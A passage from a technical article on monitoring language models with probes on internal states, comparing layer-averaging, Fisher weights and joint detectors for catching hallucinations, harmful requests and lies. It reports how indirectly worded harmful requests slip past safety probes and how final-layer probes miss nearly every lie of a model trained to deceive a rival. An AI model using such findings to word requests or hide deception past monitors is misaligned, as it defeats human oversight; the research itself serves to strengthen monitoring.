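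Shared misses account for only part of this disappointing result. At their original thresholds, the two probes let through 231 requests, 28 more than they would have if their misses had been independent. Tightening the thresholds to bring the total down to 1% let through another 45. Averaging the two probes' ranks avoided much of that loss, since a request that ranks moderately high on both can still trigger the alarm.

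Yang's formula gives the two probes, at their original thresholds, an effective number of about 1.5 independent monitors, with a floor of 1.08. The value of 1.5 is near the top of the range for Yang's pairs of judges, but the probes still let through two thirds of the requests. Two poor monitors can have a high effective number because it measures how far their misses overlap relative to their miss rates.

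### Overlap from shared difficulty

Monitors can share misses even if nothing connects their errors. Suppose each failure has its own probability $t$ of escaping a monitor, and that two monitors err independently on any given failure. The joint miss rate is then

$$P=\mathbb E[t^2]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(t),$$

where $p$ is the average miss rate. If 80% of failures are easy and escape a monitor 5% of the time, while the other 20% are hard and escape it 80% of the time, each monitor misses 20% overall. Together they miss 13%, not 4%, and the effective number is 1.27.

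A high double-fault rate therefore doesn't show why the monitors fail together. Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' overlap came from shared difficulty, using other monitors' errors to measure how hard each action was. The estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other monitors were used and what counted as a miss.

The remedy depends on why the readouts miss a failure. Reading additional layers will help if those layers encode the failure, but is pointless if no layer does. If every probe has learned the same wrong cue, the developer needs to train the probes on different data.

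### Failures that no layer encodes

A model that has learned a false statement as a fact may process it exactly as it processes true ones. Its states would then contain nothing that marks the statement as false, so truth probes at all depths would miss it. The earlier experiment with honest and lying instructions gives some support to this, since true and false statements were less clearly separated when Llama-3.1-8B did not know the truth.

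A layer can also encode the cause of a failure without encoding whether the model will fail. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, wrote 500 two- to four-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. In each of five model setups, a linear probe at the best layer distinguished altered from unaltered contexts with an AUROC above 0.98. Among the altered contexts, the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

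The model sometimes recovers from the wrong step, and the probe's score is high whether it recovers or not. Flagging every altered context would catch the failures but also flag all the recoveries. A second layer that detects the alteration equally well would not help distinguish failures from recoveries. But Goel and colleagues trained these probes to recognise the alteration, so a probe trained on the final outcome might do better.

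It is difficult to prove that no layer encodes a failure. If linear probes at every layer miss it, the signal may still be present in a nonlinear form or at another token position.

### Failures that some layers encode

Other failures occur even though the correct answer is present inside the model. In the experiment with eight nouns and their action words, Ravulapalli and colleagues separately analyzed the failed trials of the 14 models, out of 16, that made enough errors. On these trials, the probe identified the correct action word an average of 19.6 percentage points more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight words in the list (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6).

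The probe might have detected which words were in the list, or which came last, without representing the pairing. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's answer changed to match the noun in 15 of the 16 models, with an average accuracy 37.1 points above the baseline. In a separate implementation with lists of four pairs and no random tokens, a probe also recovered correct answers on failed trials in all eight models tested, with 47% to 80% accuracy against a baseline of 25%.

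These results show that many wrong answers do not come from missing information. But the median probe accuracy on failed trials in the main experiment was only 29%, so in a typical model the probe missed the correct word on most of them. Each model's accuracy is also an average for one selected layer, so it doesn't show on which trials the correct answer was present, or whether a probe at another layer would have found it on the same trials.

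Lenses provide more evidence about depth because they give a prediction at every layer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the logit lens to 11 models performing classification tasks, and compared prompts whose worked examples had correct labels with prompts whose labels were all wrong. Accuracy was similar in the early layers, then diverged sharply, continuing to rise with correct labels but falling with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this divergence occurred between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets.

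In GPT-J, switching off all layers after layer 16 raised average accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. With correct labels, it lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Switching off just the late attention heads had almost the same effect, and Halawi and colleagues traced part of this effect to heads that copy the wrong labels from the examples. GPT-J was the clearest case, as the same kind of intervention raised accuracy by less than three points in GPT2-XL and less than one in GPT-NeoX.

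Average accuracies don't show how many individual answers changed. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 47.7% without its late layers, but this is a net effect. The late layers may correct some answers and spoil others, so the share of inputs that GPT-J classified correctly without them but wrongly with them could be anywhere from 10% to 48%.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a more extreme reversal in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens gave the correct answer on nearly all items, both in the control condition and when the labels in the worked examples misled the model. By layer 14, accuracy had dropped to 49% in the control condition and 0% with the misleading examples, so almost every item in the misleading condition must have changed from right to wrong. The drop in the control condition suggests that the misleading examples were not the only cause.

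Later layers can also overturn an answer when there are no misleading examples. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes could read how many times a character occurs in a text, but the later layers made the correct count a less likely answer. The final layer's multilayer perceptron accounted for almost all of this effect, suppressing about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability on average over about 100 samples. A reduction of that size would change the answer only when two candidates were close.

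A lens at a middle layer can contradict a wrong answer that a lens near the output supports. This may not be true of trained probes, because a lens shows which answer the model favours at that layer, whereas a probe can detect a correct answer that is still in the residual stream but no longer affects the output.

### Probes that learn the same wrong cue

Probes at different layers may also agree because they learned the same shortcut from their training data, such as treating blunt wording as a sign of harm.

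In Karne's experiment, the linear probe flagged 94% of the requests when they were worded bluntly, but only 43% when they were worded indirectly with the same aim. The attention probe fell from 99% to 45%, and Latent Guard from 87% to 44%. The model answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests and only 12 of the blunt ones, so the probes did worst on the version that the model was more likely to answer. Among the indirect requests, the probes caught about two thirds or more of those that the model refused, but only 21% to 24% of those that it answered.

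Six versions of the probes, at layers 28, 29, 31 and 34, showed the same pattern. These layers are too close together to show whether a probe near the input or the output would have made the same errors. It is also unclear whether the probes learned a shortcut or read the model correctly. The model's own internal measure of harm was lower for indirect requests, so harm may have been harder to read there. Karne trained text-based guards on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. One guard's recall on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%, which suggests that guard had learned a shortcut. The same test on probes would help distinguish the two explanations.

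*False Sense of Security* (2025) covers a wider range of depths, comparing classifiers for malicious requests trained on the first, middle and last layers. All of them did well on data like their training data and much worse on other data, with similar drops at each depth. In a separate test, classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Classifiers that relied on the same shortcut would have similar accuracy, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the three classifiers failed on the same prompts.

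In another experiment, an ambiguity in the probes' training data caused errors in late probes but not early ones. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model earned a reward for reporting the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, and it learned to lie to the rival every time. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either one.

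At the final layer, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, so it ranked the trials almost exactly backwards. A monitor that compares the probe's reading with the model's answer would miss nearly every lie, because the two would agree. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same states. It had about twice as many training examples, as well as labelled rival trials, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the ambiguity, but it does show that the true bit was still readable at the final layer.

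In all the plotted cases where the late probe was reversed, a probe trained only on ally trials reached an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier layers. Reading an earlier layer would have caught lies that the final-layer monitor missed. But a developer who tests only on ally trials has no reason to prefer the earlier layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, two final-layer probes were perfect on held-out ally trials but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. The game is also unusually simple. The prompt states the bit outright, so an early probe may just be reading a copy of it.

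### The missing counts across depth

Few published studies appear to count joint misses for the same kind of probe at different depths. Karne's pair of probes comes closest, but the probes are only three layers apart and differ in type and in the tokens they read. Most other studies report an average for each layer.

We can use the score correlations from the previous section to estimate roughly how often two monitors miss the same failures. If the scores of two layers have a correlation of 0.6 among failures and follow a normal distribution, two monitors that each miss 20% of failures would jointly miss about 10%, an effective number of 1.4. At a correlation of 0.97, they would jointly miss about 17%. Both estimates assume normality, which may be least accurate for the low-scoring failures that monitors miss.

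An improvement in AUROC from combining layers can't replace the counts, because AUROC averages over all failures. Suppose 20% of failures look like non-failures at every layer, so their AUROC is 0.5, and the other 80% have an AUROC of 0.90. The overall AUROC is 0.82. If combining layers raises the second group's AUROC to 0.96, the overall AUROC rises to 0.87, although the first group is as hard to detect as before.

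A probe can also have a high AUROC but low recall at a tolerable false-positive rate. On the indirect requests, Karne's linear and attention probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92, yet each caught only about a fifth of the requests that the model answered. The gain from combining probes depends on how the developer combines their scores. Together, these two probes missed 276 requests under the any-alarm rule and 232 with averaged ranks, so neither count measures only the overlap in their misses.

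Researchers who already train a probe at every layer could count how often probes at different layers miss the same cases with little extra work. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), for instance, reports probes trained at all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B to recognise messages that describe a hazard. The model itself had missed 79 of 144 hazards. Using each message's held-out scores and the same false-positive rate for every probe, the researchers could tabulate which of those 79 hazards the probes at each pair of layers catch. Resampling the messages would then show how uncertain the estimated overlap is with so few cases.

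## Averaging layers compared with learning weights for them

In Karne's test of safety monitors, averaging two probes' ranks caught more harmful requests than flagging every request that either probe flagged. But an average gives every layer the same weight, even if one layer's probe is better than the others or two probes give the same information. A developer with labelled examples can instead learn a weight for each layer. The best possible weights always give an SNR at least as high as the average does, because equal weights are one of the options, but weights estimated from limited data may do worse than the average.

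### The best weights for two layers

Let $s$ be the vector of one example's scores at $m$ layers, $d$ the vector of gaps between the class means at those layers, and $\Sigma$ the pooled within-class covariance matrix of the scores. The weighted sum $w^\top s$ has a squared SNR of

$$J(w)=\frac{(w^\top d)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w},$$

and the weights that maximise it are

$$w_\star=\Sigma^{-1}d,\qquad J(w_\star)=d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d.$$

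They are the weights of Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from 1936, so we call them Fisher weights. No other weights do better. Since $d=\Sigma w_\star$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(w^\top\Sigma w_\star)^2\le(w^\top\Sigma w)(w_\star^\top\Sigma w_\star)$, and dividing both sides by $w^\top\Sigma w$ gives $J(w)\le J(w_\star)$.

Take two layers whose scores have a within-class variance of 1, class gaps of 1.0 and 0.8, and a within-class correlation of $r$. The Fisher weights are then proportional to $1.0-0.8r$ and $0.8-r$. The squared SNR is

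$$J(w_\star)=\frac{1.64-1.6r}{1-r^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\text{average})=\frac{1.62}{1+r}.$$

| Correlation | Weight of layer 2, if layer 1 has weight 1 | Squared SNR, Fisher weights | Squared SNR, average | Squared SNR, layer 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.36 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

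At a correlation of 0.5, the average is almost as good as the best weights. At 0.8, the second score behaves like 0.8 times the first plus unrelated noise, so it adds nothing and its best weight is zero. Averaging the two scores anyway lowers the squared SNR from 1.00 to 0.90. At 0.9, the best weight on the second score is negative, because that score is more useful for estimating the noise in the first than as separate evidence.

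The average does worse than the first layer alone once the correlation exceeds 0.62. For normally distributed scores, though, the differences in AUROC are modest. At a correlation of 0.9, the AUROC is 0.766 with Fisher weights, 0.760 with the first layer alone and 0.743 with the average.

Equal weights are optimal exactly when each layer's gap is proportional to the sum of its covariances with all layers, including itself. This holds, for example, if all layers have the same gap and variance and every pair of layers has the same correlation. Real layers won't satisfy the condition exactly, so what matters in practice is how far they depart from it.

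### How HalluTracer scores an example

The most detailed comparison of averaged and learned weights comes from the 2026 preprint on HalluTracer by Guo and colleagues, whose data also supplied the score correlations discussed earlier. HalluTracer reads the model at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. At each layer, it fits a logistic probe to the output of every attention head and keeps the head whose probe has the highest AUROC on the training data. It repeats this on three random resamples of the training data and averages the resulting scores to get one score per layer. HalluTracer then averages these scores across layers, and a final logistic regression turns that average into a probability.

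The choice of head has little effect on AUROC. In nine conditions, replacing the selected head at each layer with a random one lowered AUROC by at most 0.7 percentage points, and averaging the five best heads changed it by at most 0.1 points.

HalluTracer averages the probes' logits, which are on a log-odds scale. This gives the better layers more influence even though the nominal weights are equal. Suppose that a layer's score is normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, and that the probe's log-odds are correct. If the layer has an SNR of $\Delta$, its logits have a class gap of $\Delta^2$ and a standard deviation of $\Delta$. The logits of a layer with an SNR of 2 therefore have twice the standard deviation of those of a layer with an SNR of 1, and twice the effect on the average.

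Under the same assumptions, each layer's class gap equals its variance. If the layers were also uncorrelated, $\Sigma^{-1}d$ would be a vector of ones, so equal weights on the logits would already be the Fisher weights. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of scale by giving every layer's logits the same spread before averaging. This lowered AUROC by up to 1.1 points on TrueFalse and never raised it by more than 0.2 points on any dataset. Averaging the original logits therefore leaves less for learned weights to improve than the term "equal weighting" suggests.

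### Detection results

Guo and colleagues compared layers and weights in the same 18 conditions used for the score correlations, pairing each of six models with each of three datasets of labelled statements. They used five-fold cross-validation on each dataset.

The table compares the depth mean with a single layer, chosen by its SNR on the training data, and with Fisher weights estimated from the same data. The AUROCs are averages over the six models, in percent.

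| Dataset | Chosen layer | Fisher weights | Depth mean | Gain of depth mean over chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 1.2 to 2.2 points |
| TrueFalse | 96.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| HELM | 84.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 3.2 to 5.2 points |

The depth mean had a higher AUROC than the chosen layer in all 18 conditions, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. An unstable choice of layer does not fully explain this. On HELM, the procedure chose a different layer of Qwen2.5-7B in each of the five rounds, but it chose the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B every time, and the depth mean still scored 3.2 points higher than that layer.

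Part of the gain may arise because each probe reads only one attention head. A head supplies a small part of a layer's output, so a single layer's score may omit information that a probe on the full residual stream would find. When Guo and colleagues read the residual stream at every layer of five models instead, the depth mean's AUROC rose by about 2 points on HELM and changed by at most 0.5 points on the other two datasets. They do not report how the best single layer compares with the depth mean for those probes. Averaging all layers does not always beat using the best one; in Lee and colleagues' experiment, it gave a lower AUROC.

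Learning the weights made little difference. On average, the AUROC with Fisher weights was 0.08 points lower than with the depth mean. Fisher weights had the higher AUROC in six conditions and the depth mean in twelve. The largest difference in favour of Fisher weights was 0.56 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval2, and the largest in favour of the depth mean was 0.72 points, for Mistral-Small-24B on the same dataset.

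Fisher weights are chosen to maximise SNR, and their SNR on the test data was higher than the depth mean's in 14 of the 18 conditions, but this often failed to improve the ranking of examples. For Qwen2.5-32B on TrueFalse, SNR was 3.90 with Fisher weights and 3.57 with the depth mean. If the scores had been normally distributed, this difference would have raised AUROC from 99.4% to 99.7%, but the measured AUROC was 98.49% with Fisher weights and 98.51% with the depth mean.

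A fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, is closer to how a monitor would be used, because the detector must predict whether the model's own answer will contain a factual error. Guo and colleagues had each model answer the questions and used GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. The depth mean had an AUROC between 71% and 81%, depending on the model. They did not compare the depth mean with a single layer or with Fisher weights on this benchmark, so the evidence on weighting comes only from statements the model did not write.

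HalluTracer had a higher AUROC than all five other detectors in 23 of 24 comparisons across all four benchmarks. The exception was Qwen2.5-32B on TruthfulQA, where a detector that learns to combine several layers reached 81.3% and HalluTracer 81.0%. For the other five models on TruthfulQA, HalluTracer led the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.6 points, but its AUROC varied between test parts with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 4.4 points, so some of these leads may be due to chance.

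The comparisons with other detectors also depend on how well those detectors suit the test. One had an AUROC of 97.7% for Mistral-Small-24B on TrueFalse but only 52.7% for Llama-2-7B, which suggests it may have needed different settings for some models. The comparison between the depth mean and Fisher weights doesn't have this problem, because both use the same layer scores.

### How many layers to average

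Guo and colleagues also averaged smaller sets of layers in nine conditions covering three models and three datasets. In every condition, averaging eight evenly spaced layers gave a higher AUROC than averaging two, and averaging all layers did at least as well as averaging eight. Eight layers were enough for most of the improvement, which fits the diminishing returns that the random-intercept model predicts.

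The test with two layers is less informative than it seems, because the spacing rule always includes the first and the last layer. In a model with 32 layers, it averages these sets, counting from layer 0:

- two layers: 0 and 31
- four layers: 0, 10, 20 and 31
- eight layers: 0, 4, 8, 13, 17, 22, 26 and 31

The pair therefore contains no middle layer, although the middle layers often give the best readouts. Some of the gain from reading four or eight layers may come from adding better layers rather than from averaging out noise. A fairer test would compare two good layers, chosen on the training data, with eight.

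Averaging only the first or second half of the layers did worse than averaging all of them in all nine conditions. The second half did better than the first for Qwen2.5-7B, while the two halves performed more similarly in the two Llama models. If every pair of layers had a within-class correlation of 0.6 and all layers had equal gaps, going from 16 to 32 layers would raise the SNR by only about 1%. A larger gain from adding the other half would suggest that early and late scores are less correlated with each other than scores within one half are, and so complement each other more.

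The exact form of the average seems unimportant. Replacing the depth mean with the median, or with a mean that leaves out the most extreme tenth of the scores, changed AUROC by at most 0.3 points. The depth mean was at least as good as the median in all nine conditions, and in eight of them the two correlated above 0.99.

### Why differences between layers add little

Fisher weights can improve on the depth mean only by using differences between layers. A difference here is any weighted sum of the scores whose weights add up to zero, such as the score at layer 20 minus the score at layer 10. The Fisher ratio $R$ is the SNR with Fisher weights divided by the SNR of the depth mean. Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula for it:

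$$R^2=\chi^2+\frac{(1-t)^2}{1-\theta}.$$

The quantity $\chi$ is the SNR of the best difference divided by the SNR of the depth mean. It measures how well the differences separate the classes on their own. If all layers had the same class gap, the gap would cancel out of every difference, and $\chi$ would be 0.

The other two quantities come from a regression, fitted within each class, that predicts the depth mean from the differences. This regression explains a fraction $\theta$ of the depth mean's within-class variance. When applied to the class gaps of the differences, it predicts a fraction $t$ of the depth mean's class gap.

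Subtracting the predicted part from the depth mean leaves a remainder with $1-t$ times the gap and $1-\theta$ times the variance, so its squared SNR is $(1-t)^2/(1-\theta)$ times that of the depth mean. Within each class, this remainder is uncorrelated with all the differences. When we combine uncorrelated scores with the best weights, their squared SNRs add, which gives the two terms of the formula.

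For Llama-2-7B on HaluEval2, the training data gave $\chi=0.70$, $\theta=0.48$ and $t=0.46$. The best difference therefore had 70% of the depth mean's SNR, so differences between layers contained plenty of information. The differences also predicted 48% of the noise in the depth mean, and subtracting that noise would help if it left the signal alone. But the subtraction also removes 46% of the class gap. The formula gives

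$$R^2\approx0.48+\frac{0.54^2}{0.52}\approx1.05,$$

so Fisher weights would raise the SNR by only about 2%. If the differences had predicted the same noise but none of the class gap, the increase would have been about 55%.

For example, suppose one layer has a class gap of 2 and a variance of 3, a second has a gap of 1 and a variance of 1, and their within-class covariance is 1. The first score minus the second has a gap of 1 and a variance of 2, so its SNR is 0.71 and its AUROC is 0.69 for normally distributed scores. Yet the Fisher weights are equal, so the difference adds nothing to the average. Random variation that raises the average also tends to raise the difference, in the same proportion as a model failure does. The difference is therefore a noisier measure of what the average already measures. Here $\chi^2$, $\theta$ and $t$ are all one third, and the formula gives $R^2=1/3+2/3=1$.

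This pattern would arise if many layers responded to the same evidence, some more strongly than others. Strong evidence would then raise the average and widen the differences between layers. The measurements are consistent with this account but don't establish it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $t$ cannot exceed $\sqrt\theta\,\chi$, and it was between 87% and 96% of this maximum in every condition.

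The overlap is most striking on TrueFalse. In five of the six models, $\chi$ was above 1, so the best difference between layers separated the classes in the training data better than the depth mean did. But the differences predicted 93% to 96% of the variance in the depth mean, so Fisher weights raised the SNR by only 5% to 12%. How well the differences detect false statements on their own therefore overstates how much they add to the depth mean.

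Across all 18 conditions, the Fisher ratio estimated on the training data was between 1.02 and 1.12. The ratio of the two SNRs on the test data was between 0.97 and 1.09, and was lower than the training estimate in each condition.

Better linear weights on these scores could have improved the result only slightly, but the formula covers only linear combinations of fixed scores. A nonlinear rule for combining them could do better, and so could a detector trained on the full states of several layers.

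### The cost of estimating weights

Unlike the depth mean, Fisher weights require an estimate of how each layer's score varies with every other layer's. For $m$ layers, the covariance matrix has $m(m+1)/2$ distinct entries, which is 528 for 32 layers and 2,080 for 64.

Inverting the estimated matrix makes the problem worse. In the two-layer example with a correlation of 0.9, the inverse multiplies the sum of the two gaps by $1/1.9$ and their difference by $1/0.1$. It therefore multiplies an error in the difference by 19 times as much as an error in the sum. With 50 examples of each class, the estimated weight of the second layer would have the wrong sign about one time in eight, even if the developer knew the correlation exactly.

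In *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf (2004) call a covariance estimate well-conditioned if inverting it does not amplify estimation error. They point out that with many variables, the ordinary estimate is usually not well-conditioned and may not have an inverse. In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina compare the estimated Fisher rule with a rule that treats all variables as independent. Under broad conditions, the simpler rule does much better when the number of variables grows faster than the number of examples. If the layers' logits are correct log-odds scores from normally distributed data, treating the layers as independent means giving their logits equal weights.

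Guo and colleagues measured this effect by re-estimating the Fisher weights from smaller parts of the training data. They left the probes unchanged, so any drop in AUROC came from the weights alone. One sixteenth of the data contained about 75 to 160 examples of the rarer class. At that size, the AUROC with Fisher weights fell below that of the depth mean in all 18 conditions, by 0.2 to 9.2 points.

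Shrinkage reduces this problem by replacing the covariance estimate with

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{m}\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/m$ is the average variance of the layers. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary Fisher weights. Setting $\alpha=1$ ignores all correlations and weights each layer by its class gap. Intermediate values reduce the correlations, so in the two-layer example with a correlation of 0.9, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives the weights for a correlation of 0.45, which are both positive.

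The table shows the AUROC with weights from one sixteenth of the data minus the AUROC of the depth mean, in percentage points.

| Model | Layers | HaluEval2, no shrinkage | HaluEval2, best shrinkage | HELM, no shrinkage | HELM, best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −3.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | −4.7 | +0.1 | −4.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −4.0 | +0.2 | −4.6 | 0.0 |
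| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | −5.4 | +0.1 | −5.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | −6.4 | +0.4 | −5.8 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | −8.5 | +0.6 | −9.2 | +0.1 |

On both datasets, the loss without shrinkage was larger in models with more layers. It was below one point on TrueFalse, which has about twice as many training examples as the other dataset and much better separated classes.

The best shrinkage removed the loss in every condition, but its AUROC exceeded the depth mean's by no more than 0.6 points. With all the training data, it gained 0.24 points on average and 0.79 at most. Guo and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each condition by its performance on the test data, so these gains are upper limits for the values of $\alpha$ they tried. A developer would have to choose $\alpha$ on other data and would probably gain less.

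As Guo and colleagues reduced the training data, the estimated Fisher ratio on the training examples rose to between 1.12 and 1.59, while performance on the test data fell. A developer who judged the learned weights by their fit to the training examples would therefore have expected them to help most when they did the most harm.

The learned weights may have been at a disadvantage because the team estimated them from the probes' scores on their own training examples. Probes look more accurate on these examples than on new ones, and the difference can vary between layers, so the weights may favour layers whose probes have overfitted. The same problem affects the choice of a single layer. A developer could avoid it by estimating the weights from held-out scores, using cross-validation within the training data.

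### Older results on equal weights

Researchers in other fields had already found the same trade-off. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares equal weights with regression weights in studies predicting human outcomes. For 90 psychology students with ten predictors each, predictions from equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with first-year grades, compared with 0.57 for regression weights in cross-validation. For 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores each, regression weights predicted the diagnosis better, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights.

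The number of examples per predictor may account for the reversal. The first case had nine students per predictor, and the second had 78 patients per predictor. Dawes reports that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones. In the HalluTracer experiments, the full training data had about 19 to 90 examples of the rarer class per layer, but a sixteenth of the data had only one to six. The rule comes from a different kind of problem, but it would have predicted that equal weights do better with the smaller samples.

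Dawes attributes the success of equal weights to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones produce nearly the same predictions. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variances, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. If $X$ and $Y$ instead have a correlation of 0.6, which is typical of the layer scores on HaluEval2, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.95.

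The argument assumes that all weights have the right sign. Dawes relies on people to know whether each variable should count for or against the outcome, and a trained probe settles this by giving failures higher scores. But a highly correlated layer can have a negative Fisher weight even though its own score is higher for failures, as in the two-layer example. An average cannot use such a layer to cancel noise, so equal weights may be far from the maximum.

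Fumera and Roli (2002), in *Performance Analysis and Comparison of Linear Combiners for Classifier Fusion*, calculate how much the best non-negative weights can improve on a simple average of classifiers' outputs. If the classifiers' errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for each classifier is inversely proportional to its error above the unavoidable minimum. Weighting then reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point only if a very good classifier is combined with a few much worse ones. Gains can be larger when errors are correlated, but mostly if the classifiers differ widely in quality and some pairs are much more correlated than others.

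Fumera and Roli tested this on optical and radar images of farmland, using one classifier with an error rate of 10.0% and two with about 26%. The simple average had an error rate of 16.8%, and the best weights reduced this to 9.8%. But those weights gave the good classifier 84% of the total, and the result was only 0.2 percentage points better than using that classifier alone. They found the weights by searching on the test data, so this is the most that weighting could have achieved.

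*A theoretical and experimental analysis of linear combiners for multiple classifier systems* (Fumera and Roli, 2005) extends their earlier analysis of how the ideal gain depends on the individual classifiers and the correlation between their outputs. It again requires non-negative weights and does not address how to estimate them. Having to estimate the weights would further weaken the case for learning them, but allowing negative weights could strengthen it.

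These results suggest that a developer combining layers should first check whether some probes are much worse than the rest. Dropping those probes may give most of the benefit of learning weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a rule of this kind for their simpler deception probes, trained at six layers. They average the probes' outputs with equal weights but exclude any layer with a training loss of 0.6 or more. A constant guess would have a loss of 0.69, so the rule excludes only probes that have learned almost nothing. All six layers passed, with losses of 0.51 or less. The rule uses no test data, but it wouldn't exclude a mediocre layer.

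### Weights for a low false-positive rate

The main HalluTracer results are given as AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve. Both summarise performance over many thresholds, so they do not show how many false statements each combination catches at a tolerable false-positive rate.

The Fisher criterion does not show this either, because it averages the variances of the two classes. Suppose two combined scores each have a class gap of 2 and a pooled variance of 1. In the first, the standard deviation is 0.5 for non-failures and 1.32 for failures. In the second, these values are swapped. If the scores are normally distributed within each class, both have an AUROC of 0.92, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the first detects 74% of failures and the second less than 2%.

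*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), a study of how to combine medical test results, cites a 1993 proof by Su and Liu that the weights in Fisher's combination give the highest recall at every false-positive rate. The proof assumes that the scores have a joint normal distribution in each class and that the two covariance matrices are proportional. Without such conditions, generally no linear combination is best at every false-positive rate.

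These conditions do not seem to hold on TrueFalse, since the formula for normally distributed scores overestimated AUROC by about 0.8 to 1.6 points. The depth mean and Fisher weights nearly tied, but they may not at a false-positive rate of 1%. Either could be better at that rate, and weights chosen specifically for it could be better than both.

*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* describes statistical methods for choosing weights at a fixed false-positive rate or over a narrow range of rates. But weights estimated directly at a 1% false-positive rate depend mainly on the few highest-scoring non-failures. With 1,000 non-failures, only ten lie above the threshold, so learning dozens of layer weights from them would reintroduce estimation error. A safer first test would compare the depth mean, the best single layer and shrunken Fisher weights at the same false-positive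 rate, with thresholds set on separate data.

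## Detectors trained on several layers at once

The depth mean and Fisher weights both combine one score per layer, each produced by a separately trained probe. Any information at a layer that its probe doesn't capture is unavailable to the combination. A joint detector is instead trained on the states of several layers together, so it can use information that none of the single-layer scores contain. It also has more weights to estimate, sometimes several million. Developers often give joint detectors more tokens or more training data too, which makes it hard to tell how much the extra layers contribute.

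### Concatenated states

The simplest joint detector places the states of $m$ layers end to end and fits one linear probe to the result:

$$s=w^\top[h_1;\dots;h_m]+b=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}w_\ell^\top h_\ell+b.$$

Like the depth mean, the joint probe sums one linear score per layer. With six layers of 4,096 dimensions, six separate probes have 24,582 parameters and the joint probe has 24,577. Training minimises the error of each separate probe on its own, but for the joint probe it minimises the error of the sum, so the weights at one layer depend on the information in the other layers.

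Suppose the state at layer 20 has a coordinate $c+n$, where $c$ is $+1$ for failures and $-1$ for non-failures and $n$ is random noise. The state at layer 40 has a coordinate that contains only $n$. A separate probe at layer 40 gives this coordinate no weight because it doesn't distinguish the classes. The depth mean of the two probes' scores therefore keeps all the noise. Fisher weights can't remove it either, because neither score provides $n$ separately to subtract. A joint probe can subtract the layer-40 coordinate from the layer-20 coordinate and recover $c$ exactly.

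This advantage is smaller than it looks. Unless an intervening layer has cancelled it, the coordinate $c+n$ is still present in the residual stream at layer 40, where a single probe could make the same subtraction.

A joint linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't detect a false answer that shows only as a mismatch between an early and a late readout, but a nonlinear detector can.

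Concatenation is already used outside research prototypes. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers++, a defence against jailbreaks, as a system that concatenates layers linearly and scores text as it streams.

### Attention over layers

A linear probe gives each layer the same weights for every text. In Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP), the influence of a layer can vary from text to text. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), build the detector in five steps:

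1. Read the state at every layer at the last token of the model's response.
2. Multiply each state by a learned matrix that reduces it to 128 numbers.
3. Arrange the reduced states as a sequence, one item per layer, and put an extra learned vector at the start.
4. Pass the sequence through one or two transformer encoder layers.
5. Apply a linear classifier to the output at the extra vector's position.

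In the encoder, an attention head computes a weighted sum over layers,

$$o=\sum_\ell a_\ell v_\ell,\qquad a_\ell=\frac{\exp(q^\top k_\ell/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j\exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

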